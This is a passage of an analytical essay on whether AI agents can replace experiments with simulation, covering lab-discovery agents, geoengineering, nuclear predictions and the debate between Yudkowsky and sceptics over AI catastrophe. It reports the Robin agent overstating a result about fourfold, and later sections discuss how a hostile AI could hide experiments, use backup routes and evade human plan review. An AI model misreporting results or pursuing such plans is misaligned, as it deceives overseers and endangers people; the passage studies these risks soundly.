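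The researchers tested five of the top candidates in cells. One, Y-27632, increased the uptake of debris, an effect reported in an earlier paper from Robin's search. Robin then proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The strongest was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*, a summary of the project, lists a second hit, KL001.

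By Robin's analysis, ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold compared with cells that received only the solvent used to dissolve the drugs. A human analysis of the experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses showed a benefit, but the agent's figure is more than four times as large, so an agent can overstate a result even after someone has done the experiment. The version of the study published in *Nature* in May 2026 adds tests in cells taken directly from human retinas (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*).

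### How many experiments these agents saved

| Project | Tested | Worked | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, chosen by specialists | 5 | 3 | Cells without leukaemia |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, no earlier evidence | 3 | 1 | Cells without leukaemia |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | 3 | 2 | Known drugs, tested alongside |
| Robin, first round | 5 | Y-27632 chosen for follow-up | Solvent only |
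| Robin, second round | 10 | Ripasudil strongest | Solvent only |
| A-Lab, as corrected in 2026 | 57 | 36 | No comparison group |

None of these comparisons measures how many experiments the agent saved. That would require running the same tests on a second group of candidates, chosen at random or by people without the agent. If only 5% of approved drugs inhibited leukaemia cells, a laboratory would need to test 20 on average to find one that did, and Co-Scientist's 60% success rate would cut that to fewer than two. But if half of approved drugs inhibited the cells, five random picks would include at least three successes half of the time. Specialists also chose the five drugs from a longer list, so they deserve some of the credit.

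In the table, only the A-Lab used robots to do the experiments. *Representation of research hypotheses* describes Adam, an earlier "robot scientist" that chose its own experiments and could start about 1,000 a day. Robots like these make real feedback cheaper and faster but don't replace it. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, there is still little evidence that AI can run the whole cycle of biomedical research.

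### Some measurements have to be possible

Every saving described here depends on real measurements. Without any, prediction-powered inference gives only the average prediction, including its bias, and a measurement can't replace 6.5 others if nobody can make it. An agent can still rank candidates without tests, but nobody would find out that two of its five leukaemia drugs had failed. People also wouldn't know ρ for that kind of question, so they couldn't tell whether to expect 70% of the best candidate's gain or none of it.

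The measurements also have to be relevant to the claim. Binimetinib, one of Co-Scientist's three successes, inhibited most of the leukaemia lines at only 2 nanomolar. But it had earlier shown limited efficacy when given alone to patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, but the cell tests can't show whether that would work. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) therefore argues that the experiments support a claim about particular cell lines, not the discovery of a new treatment.

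## Why a world-changing intervention lies outside past evidence

Researchers could at least test Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs in cells. For some plans, nobody can make the relevant measurement in advance, because only the plan itself would create the conditions to measure. An action that alters conditions for most people at once, such as cooling the whole planet, is a *world-changing intervention*. The argument that substitute evidence can't cover such an action has three steps:

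1. Documents, data and simulators all rest on past observations.
2. A world-changing intervention creates conditions that nobody has observed.
3. Nobody can therefore check its effects before someone carries it out.

The first step is close to right, because even a simulator that uses physical laws depends on the observations that established those laws. The main exception is pure calculation, such as working through a game with known rules.

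The second step is harder to judge because every action is new in some respect. Engineers can predict that a new bridge will hold a truck before any truck has crossed it. The conclusion therefore follows only if the intervention is new in a way that changes its effects.

### Four kinds of novelty

| Kind of novelty | In the lake | In a larger plan |
|---|---|---|
| Untried combination | The town adds two products that other towns have used only separately | A government links several tested technologies into one system |
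| Untried scale | The agent goes from one bay to every lake in the country | A country keeps particles in the upper air for decades, when volcanoes have done so for a year or two |
| People who adapt | Residents change their habits when they hear about the treatment | Companies and other governments respond to the plan |
| Effects that cannot be undone | The dose kills the last fish of a local species | A released organism spreads beyond recall |

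A combination can cause harm even if every ingredient has a good record. Suppose a phosphorus binder contains aluminium, which does little harm in neutral water, and a second product makes the water slightly acidic, which the fish can tolerate. Acid dissolves aluminium into a form that can kill fish, so using both products could kill fish that would survive either one alone.

A small trial may not predict the effects of a large intervention because it leaves its surroundings almost unchanged. Treating one lake hardly affects the price of the chemical, so it wouldn't show that treating every lake in the country could exhaust the supply. Reweighting old results to fit a new case, which Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability, can't help if none of those results comes from a similar scale.

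Irreversible effects are new in a different sense, because there may be no second attempt in the same system that could use what was learned from the first, even if the outcome has happened elsewhere. Historical records also can't include a catastrophe that killed everyone, since no one would have survived to record it. A long history without such a catastrophe is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a long history without dam failures, for example.

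### The Lucas critique

Past data can be a poor guide to the effects of a new policy because people adapt to it. The economist Robert Lucas raised this problem in 1976 about the statistical models that governments were using to compare policies. He argued that people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the decisions that produced the data. He concluded that a policy change "will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

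The standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose a company sees the price of its product rise faster than it expected. It thinks that demand for the product has grown, so it hires more people. If all companies behave like this, unemployment might follow this rule, with all figures in percent:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For twenty years, inflation varies unpredictably around 2%, and everyone expects 2%. Unemployment is 7% in years with no inflation, 6% in years with 2%, and 5% in years with 4%. An economist who has only these figures will find a perfect fit:

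unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

The government wants 4% unemployment, so it raises inflation to 6%. In the first year this works, because people still expect 2%. Then they notice the new policy and expect 6% inflation, and unemployment returns to 6%. Inflation is now three times its former average, and the country has no more jobs than before. To get back to 4% unemployment, the government would have to surprise everyone again with 10% inflation, and later with 14%.

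Another twenty years of the old data wouldn't have revealed the problem, because expected inflation never changed in that data. A trial might not have revealed it either, since a one-year experiment would have looked like a success.

Prediction is still possible under Lucas's critique. An economist who knew the first equation, including the role of expectations, would have predicted the failure. Lucas's remedy was roughly to gain that kind of knowledge by modelling people's aims and how they form expectations, then to derive their behaviour under the new policy. These predictions are only as good as the model of people. Economists also disagree about how often the problem is large in practice. Some Keynesian economists tested for shifts in behaviour and concluded that the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s mostly had other causes.

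An agent that uses a language model to simulate the town's residents has the same difficulty, because the model was trained on text by people who had never heard of the plan.

### A test as large as the deployment

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the Earth by adding reflective particles to the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions do this naturally. Mount Pinatubo released about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1991, and the planet was about half a degree cooler the next year. The Royal Society's 2025 briefing *Solar radiation modification* estimates that a sustained cooling of about 1°C would take roughly as much sulphur dioxide every year as Pinatubo released.

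In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues claimed that nobody can test the use of airborne particles to reflect sunlight without full-scale implementation. One of their two main reasons concerned how the particles grow. Researchers can release gas from aircraft into clean air and watch particles form, but in a real deployment the new gas would enter air that already held a cloud of particles. The old particles would then grow larger and reflect less sunlight per tonne. Nobody can study this growth properly without first making a large, lasting cloud.

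The other reason is that natural variation hides small effects. Suppose the global temperature varies by about 0.1 degrees from year to year, and scientists want a cooling of *s* degrees to be at least three times the standard error of its average over *n* years. The standard error is 0.1/√*n*, so they need:

*n* = (0.3/*s*)²

A test that cools the planet by 0.1 degrees would take 9 years, one that cools it by 0.05 degrees would take 36, and one that cools it by 0.01 degrees would take 900. Halving the cooling quadruples the time. A real test would be harder still, because greenhouse gases also change the temperature during the test, and rainfall in a single region varies much more than the global temperature.

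MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied that a smaller test could still be informative. They proposed switching the cooling on and off every few years, so that scientists could separate changes that follow the same rhythm from slow background trends. Using a climate model, they estimated that a ten-year test with about a tenth of the strength needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide could establish with 90% confidence that the climate's response to a full-strength intervention is at most 1.5°C above the best estimate.

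This limit is rather loose, given that a gradual doubling of carbon dioxide warmed the model by only 2.2°C. Measuring the response to within 25% would take several decades, even with a test more than twice as strong. A short test would not show effects that develop slowly, such as changes in ocean currents.

The reply from MacMynowski and colleagues also depends on the climate responding roughly in proportion to the size of the intervention. They checked this in a model by dimming the sun by different amounts. When the dimming was four times as strong, the temperature response per unit of dimming changed by less than 25% over more than two thirds of the Earth's surface. But the test would be meant to check whether such models are right, so we can't use the model to settle what a small test would prove. Dimming a simulated sun also doesn't show how particles grow, which they treat as a separate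 question. I think they refute the claim that nothing short of full scale is informative, but not the claim that the most important results would come only from something very like deployment. They concede that "sub-scale deployment" would be an accurate name for their test.

A short test could be misleading. In one climate model, dimming of sunlight that varied over 2 years changed Indian rainfall about six times as much, per degree of global temperature change, as dimming that varied over 64 years. Land cools faster than the sea, and this temporary difference weakens the monsoon. Someone extrapolating directly from a brief test or a volcanic eruption would therefore greatly overestimate the drought caused by each degree of cooling.

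Even at full scale, feedback is slow. In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (2026) analysed existing simulations of five ways of injecting particles, such as at the equator or near the poles. All five aim for the same global temperature but have different regional effects. They trained a program to identify the method from each year's temperatures, rainfall and sea ice. It became reliable only 8–14 years after the injections began. Identification may take longer in the real world, because the training and test data came from the same climate model, and the real climate will differ from any model.

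### Three nuclear predictions

One reply to the novelty argument is that a sound theory can predict correctly outside the range of the data that support it. The history of nuclear weapons includes a clear case where such a prediction succeeded and another where it failed.

During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to make more of them fuse, and so on around the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, estimated the probability as very low. But nobody had measured how readily the nuclei react. The first test took place in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

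Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument the following year. A nuclear fire can spread only if the reactions heat the air faster than it loses energy as radiation. They didn't know the reaction rate, so they assumed nuclei react about as often as their size allows, and they made the more dangerous assumption wherever else they were unsure. The losses still exceeded the gains. In the 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reaction and found it was less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

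The team only had to show that the reaction rate was below a certain level, so they could succeed without knowing the rate itself. Even so, their report called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Teller had written in 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts".

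Planners expected Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954, to yield 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it yielded 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Brookings' *Castle Bravo* traces the mistake to the fuel, a lithium compound in which only 40% of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6. The designers had treated lithium-7, which made up most of the rest, as nearly inert, but it also reacted in the explosion.

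Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, report that about 665 islanders received excessive radiation, and call Bravo the only American nuclear test that promptly harmed civilians. The error in the yield estimate wasn't the only cause of the exposure, because the winds also affected where the fallout went.

The third case is the upkeep of existing nuclear weapons. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, after more than a thousand tests. Its laboratories now use simulations and experiments on materials and components to judge whether ageing weapons would still work. This shows that simulation can replace full-scale experiments, but engineers calibrated the programs on the earlier explosions, and the weapons are close to designs that were tested then.

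| Prediction | What was new | What the prediction had to get right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The atmosphere won't ignite | The first nuclear explosion | Whether losses exceed gains | Correct |
| Castle Bravo will yield 6 megatons | A new fuel | A specific number | 15 megatons |
| Old weapons still work | Age and replaced parts | Small departures from tested designs | No explosive test to compare it with |

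How new something looks is a poor guide to how well people can predict it. The first atomic explosion had less precedent than Castle Bravo, which followed a successful hydrogen bomb test in 1952. But it was easier to predict that the first explosion would not ignite the atmosphere than to predict Castle Bravo's yield. The atmospheric prediction had a large margin for error, while the yield calculation had to include every important reaction.

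The designers of Castle Bravo could perhaps have set a pessimistic limit too. If they had counted all the lithium as fuel and assumed that yield grows in proportion, they would have got 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 megatons. The exact match with the actual yield is luck, because yields don't scale so simply, but even a crude limit would have given them reason to prepare for a much larger explosion. Such a limit works only for ingredients that someone knows are there, and it is useless when the worst case is unacceptable but unlikely. If scientists made the most dangerous assumption about every uncertain process in the monsoon, they would have to rule out both injecting particles and letting the planet warm.

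### What a theory may leave out

A prediction can leave something out and still be right about the danger people thought to ask about, while missing another. Wiescher and Langanke point out that Teller's team also omitted a reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. The omission didn't affect the prediction about whether the air would ignite, but the reaction had a worldwide effect. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

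Unknown omissions limit how much confidence any calculation can justify. The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues made this point in 2010 about very small risks with very high stakes. The total probability of a disaster is:

P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated risk. Finding flaws in the calculation, or a second argument that doesn't share its assumptions, therefore changes the total risk estimate much more than making the calculation more precise.

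An agent can look for omissions by reading widely and may find a measurement that the planners missed. It could also ask other agents to check its work. But the agents that ranked laboratory experiments agreed with one another more than with the results, so several agents may well overlook the same reaction.

### A new whole from tested parts

Engineers regularly build things that have never existed by combining parts they have already tested. For a new bridge, they test the steel, measure the ground, and use well-established equations to work out how the parts will share the load, without building a trial bridge first. An agent could similarly divide a new plan into steps and look for evidence about each one. This is a strong reply to the claim that no evidence can bear on a new plan.

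*When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* (O'Loughlin and Visioni, 2025) explains that climate models give different global results for aerosol injection because they use different rough rules for how particles form and stick together. A balloon experiment that releases a few hundred grams of material could help scientists correct such a rule without measurably affecting the climate.

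Research on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth is growing. The website SRM360 reports that a British government agency has committed £56.8 million to the field. Five of the projects the agency announced in 2025 involve outdoor experiments, including one on particles for the stratosphere. But Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes most work as still modelling, and public experiments have met strong opposition.

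The reply fails when the parts interact in untested ways. O'Loughlin and Visioni acknowledge that small experiments can't resolve most of the large-scale uncertainties. A balloon experiment can't show how the monsoon would change, because that depends on how particles, winds, oceans and land affect one another across the globe.

The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of parts. A plan with 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts, and a plan with 20 has 190. Suppose each pair independently has a 1% chance of interacting in a harmful way that nobody expects. The chance that no pair does is 0.99⁴⁵, or 64%, for the smaller plan and 0.99¹⁹⁰, or 15%, for the larger one. Testing every pair would help, but it could miss harms that arise only when three parts interact, and 20 parts form 1,140 groups of three.

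Bridge designers largely avoid this problem because they understand how loads pass from one part to the next, and they add a safety margin. They had to learn some of this from bridges that collapsed. Other systems are harder to divide into separate parts. In the lake, algae, plants, fish and mud all affect one another, and nobody designed them to work independently.

### Taking one step at a time

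The remaining reply is that the agent can carry out a plan in steps. If each step gives feedback before the next begins, the agent never has to predict very far beyond what it has seen.

Staging works very well when there are several similar systems. Suppose a region has ten lakes that all respond alike. As in the earlier calculation, the plan has a 0.6 probability of working, success is worth 100 per lake, and failure does 1,000 in damage per lake. Treating all ten at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 10,000 = −3,400. Treating one lake first, and the rest only if that succeeds, has an expected value of 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 200. Staging makes the plan worthwhile even though nobody has become better at predicting whether it will work.

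With only one lake, or one planet, the steps have to be smaller versions of the same action. They give less reliable feedback because the response may change suddenly. Suppose the town plans to raise the dose from 10 units to 50 in steps of 10, and the fish are unharmed up to 45 units but die above that. The first four doses will do no harm and give no sign that the fifth will kill the fish. People may likewise put up with several small changes to a policy and then revolt at the next.

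Feedback may also arrive too late to guide the intervention. The Royal Society expects that scientists could detect the injected particles within days and their effect on the planet's energy balance in about a year, but that confidently detecting a change in surface temperature might take decades. In the simulations that Petchetti and Visioni used, the cooling reaches its full target ten years after the start. The regional differences between strategies become recognisable at about that time, so a government following this schedule would finish scaling up before it could use those differences to check whether it was getting the climate it had planned. A slower schedule would provide more feedback but leave the planet hotter in the meantime.

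Finally, a staged plan is safe only if people can stop it. They could physically halt the injections, but that wouldn't restore the world as it was before. According to the Royal Society briefing, the climate would return within one to two decades to nearly the state it would have been in without the injections. If greenhouse gases had kept building up under a large artificial cooling, the sudden warming would probably do great harm. Phasing out the particles would reduce that harm, but someone would have to keep injecting them for years after the decision to stop.

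Some actions can't be reversed. Although a town can stop adding a chemical to its lake, it can't recall a fish species it has introduced once the fish have reached the river. Earlier steps, from tanks to fenced ponds, can all provide feedback that makes the final prediction much better. But the town still has to know which step is the last one it can reverse, because if it misjudges how well a fence holds, it may find out only after the fish have escaped.

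## Whether an agent could carry out a catastrophic plan without trial and error

Like a government planning to cool the planet, an agent planning a catastrophe could not rehearse the full plan. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether that would stop the agent.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an AI much more capable than people could overpower them if it had some way to affect the outside world. He illustrates this with microscopic machines that the AI would design and get unsuspecting people to build. He calls the example a lower bound, since a real AI might think of something better.

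He also expects such an AI to need much less evidence than people do. One bit of new information can rule out at most half of the probability spread over the competing hypotheses, but he thinks this limit is very high. Twenty unpredictable yes-or-no answers could single out one hypothesis among about a million. But to get close to the limit, the AI would need to have the right hypothesis among the million it considers and work out what each one predicts, which may take more computation than it has.

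Yudkowsky believes people will get no second try at aligning an AI system that is able to kill everyone. They can experiment safely on weak systems, but a serious mistake with one that powerful could leave nobody to learn from it. He thinks people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky treats trial and error as essential for people and mostly optional for the AI. A comment on the forum post *We will be around in 30 years* objects that the AI also has to succeed on its first try, may be working from false information, and would have to hide its experiments. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He writes that an AI couldn't fail a thousand times at a task this large, because people would notice, so its abilities would have to work far outside the conditions it trained in. His argument describes what such an AI would need, but doesn't show that anyone will build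 one.

### The sceptics' argument

In *Contra EY* (2022), Nikita Sokolsky objects that Yudkowsky assumes without argument that the AI can manage without much trial and error. Sokolsky grants that people can be very fast when they build on earlier work. Moderna made the first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus, but by his count this came 36 years after the first synthetic mRNA. He estimates that a technology as new as Yudkowsky's machines would take at least 30 years, however clever the AI, because the AI would depend on people for physical work.

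Some of his history is doubtful. He says mass-produced aeroplanes arrived 27 years after the Wright brothers began, but factories were already building aircraft by the thousand in the First World War. A commenter adds that hardly anyone worked on some of these inventions for long periods, so the number of years overstates how much work the inventions took.

Sokolsky doesn't think AI is safe. He expects Yudkowsky's prediction to come true eventually, after an AI has spent decades persuading people to let it run experiments and supply chains. So he and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about how much time people would have to react.

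*Contra EY* also cites the commenter anonymousaisafety, who argues that the AI couldn't replace the experiments with simulation. More accurate simulations take longer to run. The commenter gives the example of an Nvidia AI tool that cuts a circuit calculation from three hours to three seconds but is only 94% accurate, so engineers would still want to run the slow version before manufacturing anything. Even slow simulations may not be accurate enough. Physicists, for example, can't reliably calculate band gaps to within 1%.

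Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI points out that an agent can't deduce some facts. For example, a government planning an invasion needs to know the other side's troop positions, secret weapons and morale, which even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't provide.

### Replacing experiments with thought

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to this kind of objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that experiments would slow an AI down, and compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel. Travelling ten times as fast cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast.

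In general, suppose a share *w* of a project's time goes on waiting for the physical world, and thinking becomes *k* times as fast. Then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*)

However large *k* is, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/*w*. If a third of Sokolsky's 30 years is physical waiting, the work would still take 10 years even if thinking were instant. If a tenth is waiting, it would take 3 years.

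Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would also shorten the waiting by finding faster tests, running many at once, or designing one complicated experiment to answer several questions. If the 10 years consist of 20 six-month experiments, running five at a time would reduce the total to 2 years. This would work only if the AI could design the later experiments without seeing the results of the earlier ones. The Human Genome Project, one of their examples, finished two years early thanks to better methods and equipment, but it still took 13 years.

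They also think that existing data often already contain the answer. Einstein's general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, so careful thinkers could accept the theory before observers of the 1919 eclipse confirmed that the sun's gravity bends starlight.

The history of that test supports both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares say it took eight years, which is right only counting from 1911, when Einstein published a prediction of the bending that was half the correct value. He corrected it in 1915 without any new measurement of starlight, so thinking was enough to fix the error. But for four years, one of the best physicists in history had the wrong prediction, and a plan that relied on it could have failed.

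Their last suggestion is to build something that works whichever theory is right. They say engineers gave GPS satellites one clock setting that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This is a good way to handle a known uncertainty, but it wouldn't have helped the designers of Castle Bravo, who didn't know that lithium-7 mattered.

### How much a plan has to predict

The sceptical argument has three premises:

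1. The plan works only if the agent can accurately predict its effects.
2. Reading and simulation can't make the predictions accurate enough.
3. The experiments that could do so would be slow, or people would notice them.

An agent can often make a plan less dependent on accurate predictions. For example, it could choose steps that work under a wide range of conditions, much as bridge designers leave a safety margin. Commenters on *Contra EY* suggest that an AI could favor designs that are easy to simulate and prepare several routes to each goal.

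Suppose a plan has ten steps, and any one route to a step has a 94% chance of working:

| Routes the agent can try at each step | Chance that all ten steps work |
|---|---|
| One | 54% |
| Three, which fail independently | 99.8% |
| Three, but a third of each route's failures come from a mistake they all share | 82% |
| Three, but each failure has a 50% chance of exposing the plan and ending it | 73% |

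Backup routes help a great deal, though less when they share a wrong assumption or when failures attract attention. They can't make up for very poor predictions. If each route had a 50% chance of working, the whole plan would have only a 26% chance of succeeding, even with three independent routes per step.

If a plan's early steps look harmless, an agent could also get feedback from them, but it could not try out a final step that it can take only once.

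The precision a plan needs also depends on its aim. A reader of Understanding AI commented that disabling vehicles is easier than navigating roads, and many other systems that need all their parts to work are also easier to disable than to operate. Killing everyone is much harder than causing great harm, because the plan would have to succeed everywhere, including against people who had started to resist. To outlive humanity, an AI would also have to replace the human labour it depends on. Sokolsky mentions that even making a pencil takes mines, railways, ships and the work of tens of millions of people.

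Sokolsky argues that the plans of an AI that doesn't care whether it survives would either need decades of research or be ones people can already carry out, and that in the second case AI would only somewhat increase the risk. The claim about the second case isn't convincing. Some catastrophes that people could cause haven't happened partly because few people want them, and most of those who do lack the necessary skill or patience. An agent with both the aim and the skill could make such a catastrophe much more likely without inventing anything.

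The premise that a plan needs accurate prediction is therefore strongest for plans to cause human extinction with a new technology. It is much weaker for plans to cause a catastrophe short of extinction by existing means, which could still kill a very large number of people.

### Software, biology and politics

How much simulation can contribute depends on the domain:

| Domain | Can an agent practise on an exact copy? | What it may still not know |
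|---|---|---|
| Software | Often | How the real system differs from the copy, and how its defenders will react |
| Factories and machines | Partly | Delays, worn parts and faulty assembly |
| Biology | No | How individuals differ, and interactions that nobody has measured |
| Politics | No | Private information, and how people will react once they learn of the plan |

The sceptical argument is weakest for software, because an agent with a copy of a program can test many approaches on it in private, and one that works on the copy may also work on the original.

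As anonymousaisafety notes, no factory is fully automatic, and making a computer chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks from raw materials to finished product. An AI could perhaps shorten this, but it would need new machines, which also take time to build.

Biology is harder to predict because living things vary and their parts interact in ways that one protein's shape doesn't reveal.

In politics, people respond to one another and to the plan itself. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, describes spending weeks preparing strategies for the board game Twilight Imperium, which takes about 12 hours to play. He knew all the rules, but his predictions were usually useless after five minutes because he couldn't anticipate what the other players would do.

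Many large plans cross several of these domains. If a plan begins with software but its success depends on how governments respond, an agent can't predict the outcome just by testing on an exact copy of the software.

### Slow experiments and hidden ones

Slow experiments can delay a catastrophic plan without exposing it. In Sokolsky's scenario, the experiments take decades but raise no alarm, and people willingly help the AI with them because they expect better living standards. The delay protects people only if someone uses the time to work out what the experiments are for.

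The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think the need for experiments will slow AI down more generally. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" contrasts AlphaZero, which mastered chess in a few hours, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand testing. They expect "hard limits" on learning wherever it requires experiments on people or organisations, because societies probably won't allow such experiments to grow rapidly.

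In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguishes tasks limited by computation, such as chess, from those limited by knowledge, such as medical research. He argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". If so, more computation would help much less with most tasks than it did with chess.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project disputes this. Its forecasters point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and see no reason why AI shouldn't learn from as little data as people do, or less. They also argue that the most aggressive companies, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. Their example is the untested update after which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in front of a huge audience.

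The point about aggressive companies is good because a limit that depends on social approval doesn't stop people who ignore it. The driving example is less convincing because a teenager has already spent 16 years watching how objects and people move, so the lessons aren't their only data. Using data better also doesn't help when the data don't exist.

Reed's argument centres on this last point. He thinks that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs the internet contains descriptions and advice but no step-by-step record of someone doing the work. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the product. He doubts that simulation can fill the gap, since a developer can't check a simulation of a task that nobody in the company understands. Some of the missing information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until they choose.

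He concludes that AI systems working on their own in a data centre won't quickly become better than people at everything, because they would first need widespread use in the real economy. If he is right, this delays very capable agents but doesn't rule them out, since companies are trying to achieve that kind of use. An agent used by thousands of paying businesses would also collect feedback that it lacked in the data centre.

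The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI will affect jobs slowly but not their view of the risks. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens also grants that adoption is slow in areas where safety matters, but thinks Kapoor and Narayanan understate AI's impact. The pair replied to Thompson in May 2026 that their argument about jobs depends on how slowly organisations adopt new tools. An attacker doesn't have to wait for that adoption, so they base their argument about misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. The slow adoption of AI in hospitals is therefore weak evidence about how soon someone could use an agent to do damage.

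### Accidents that nobody intended

Poor predictions make a deliberate catastrophe harder to carry out, but they make accidents more likely. Suppose one agent has a harmful plan that works only if ten predictions are all right. Another agent has good intentions and considers ten projects, each with a hidden danger that would cause irreversible harm. It checks every project in a simulator and goes ahead if it finds no danger:

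| Chance that each prediction or check is right | The harmful plan works | The well-meaning agent misses at least one danger |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 60% | 40% |
| 75% | 6% | 94% |

At 75%, the harmful plan almost always fails, but the well-meaning agent almost always causes a disaster. Weak prediction would therefore provide a safety margin only if agents knew how weak their predictions were and held back. In the laboratory-ranking tests, the agents that stated an expected score were usually too optimistic.

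The well-meaning agent could avoid most of this risk by treating a simulation that shows no problems as weak evidence and asking for a real test. But training it to finish projects quickly may have removed that caution. Competition could have the same effect if companies that wait for tests lose business to those that don't.

Tools can also look much better in their developers' tests than in use. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay describes a program by the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when Epic tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that automatic graders accept on the SWE-bench test. An AI that uses such tests to improve itself could become more confident but no more reliable.

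Doctors could discover the sepsis program's failures because they later saw which patients fell ill. An agent that releases an organism or changes the climate might get equally clear feedback, but too late to use it.

Overconfidence is dangerous in a hostile agent too. An agent that trusts a faulty simulation may go ahead with a plan that it would have reason to delay if it knew the plan would probably fail. The plan could kill many people even if it didn't give the agent control of anything. One failed attempt would not end the risk, because other agents could try. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, and 100 agents tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. Early failures might lead people to improve their defences, but later agents would also learn from them what to avoid.

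### Why overseers can't simply check the plan

Yudkowsky argues that having people approve an agent's plans fails as a safeguard for very capable systems, because human overseers can't consider every option the AI has considered or tell from a plan alone what it will do in the real world. He compares them to people in the thirteenth century looking at a complete design for an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because they don't know the physics involved.

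He goes too far when he says that people could not check any plan powerful enough to help. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a mathematical proof. But to check a plan for treating a lake or cooling the planet, overseers would have to predict the effects of something nobody has tried, which is the same problem the agent had. If they rely on the agent's simulation, they also inherit its errors.

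Overseers can't easily find out how good their judgment is. Suppose 1 in 100 proposed plans would cause a catastrophe, and overseers reject 90% of the catastrophic plans and approve 90% of the others. Only about 1 in 900 approved plans would be catastrophic, so the overseers would probably see hundreds of successes in a row and conclude that their process works. Over 1,000 approved plans, though, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 67%. If the overseers caught only half of the catastrophic plans, their record would look much the same until the first disaster.

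Overseers would benefit from practicing on old cases, such as disguised versions of past projects, some of which failed. They can also get real feedback from reversible projects. Neither method would show how well they judge a new kind of plan with irreversible effects. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that rapid change may leave institutions no time for "slow trial and error".

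In a guide to their essay, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan warn policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction" and recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and respond to harms that nobody foresaw. This is sensible for damage that people can repair. But overseers would need to be able to refuse a plan that could do irreparable harm, even when they can't find anything wrong with it.
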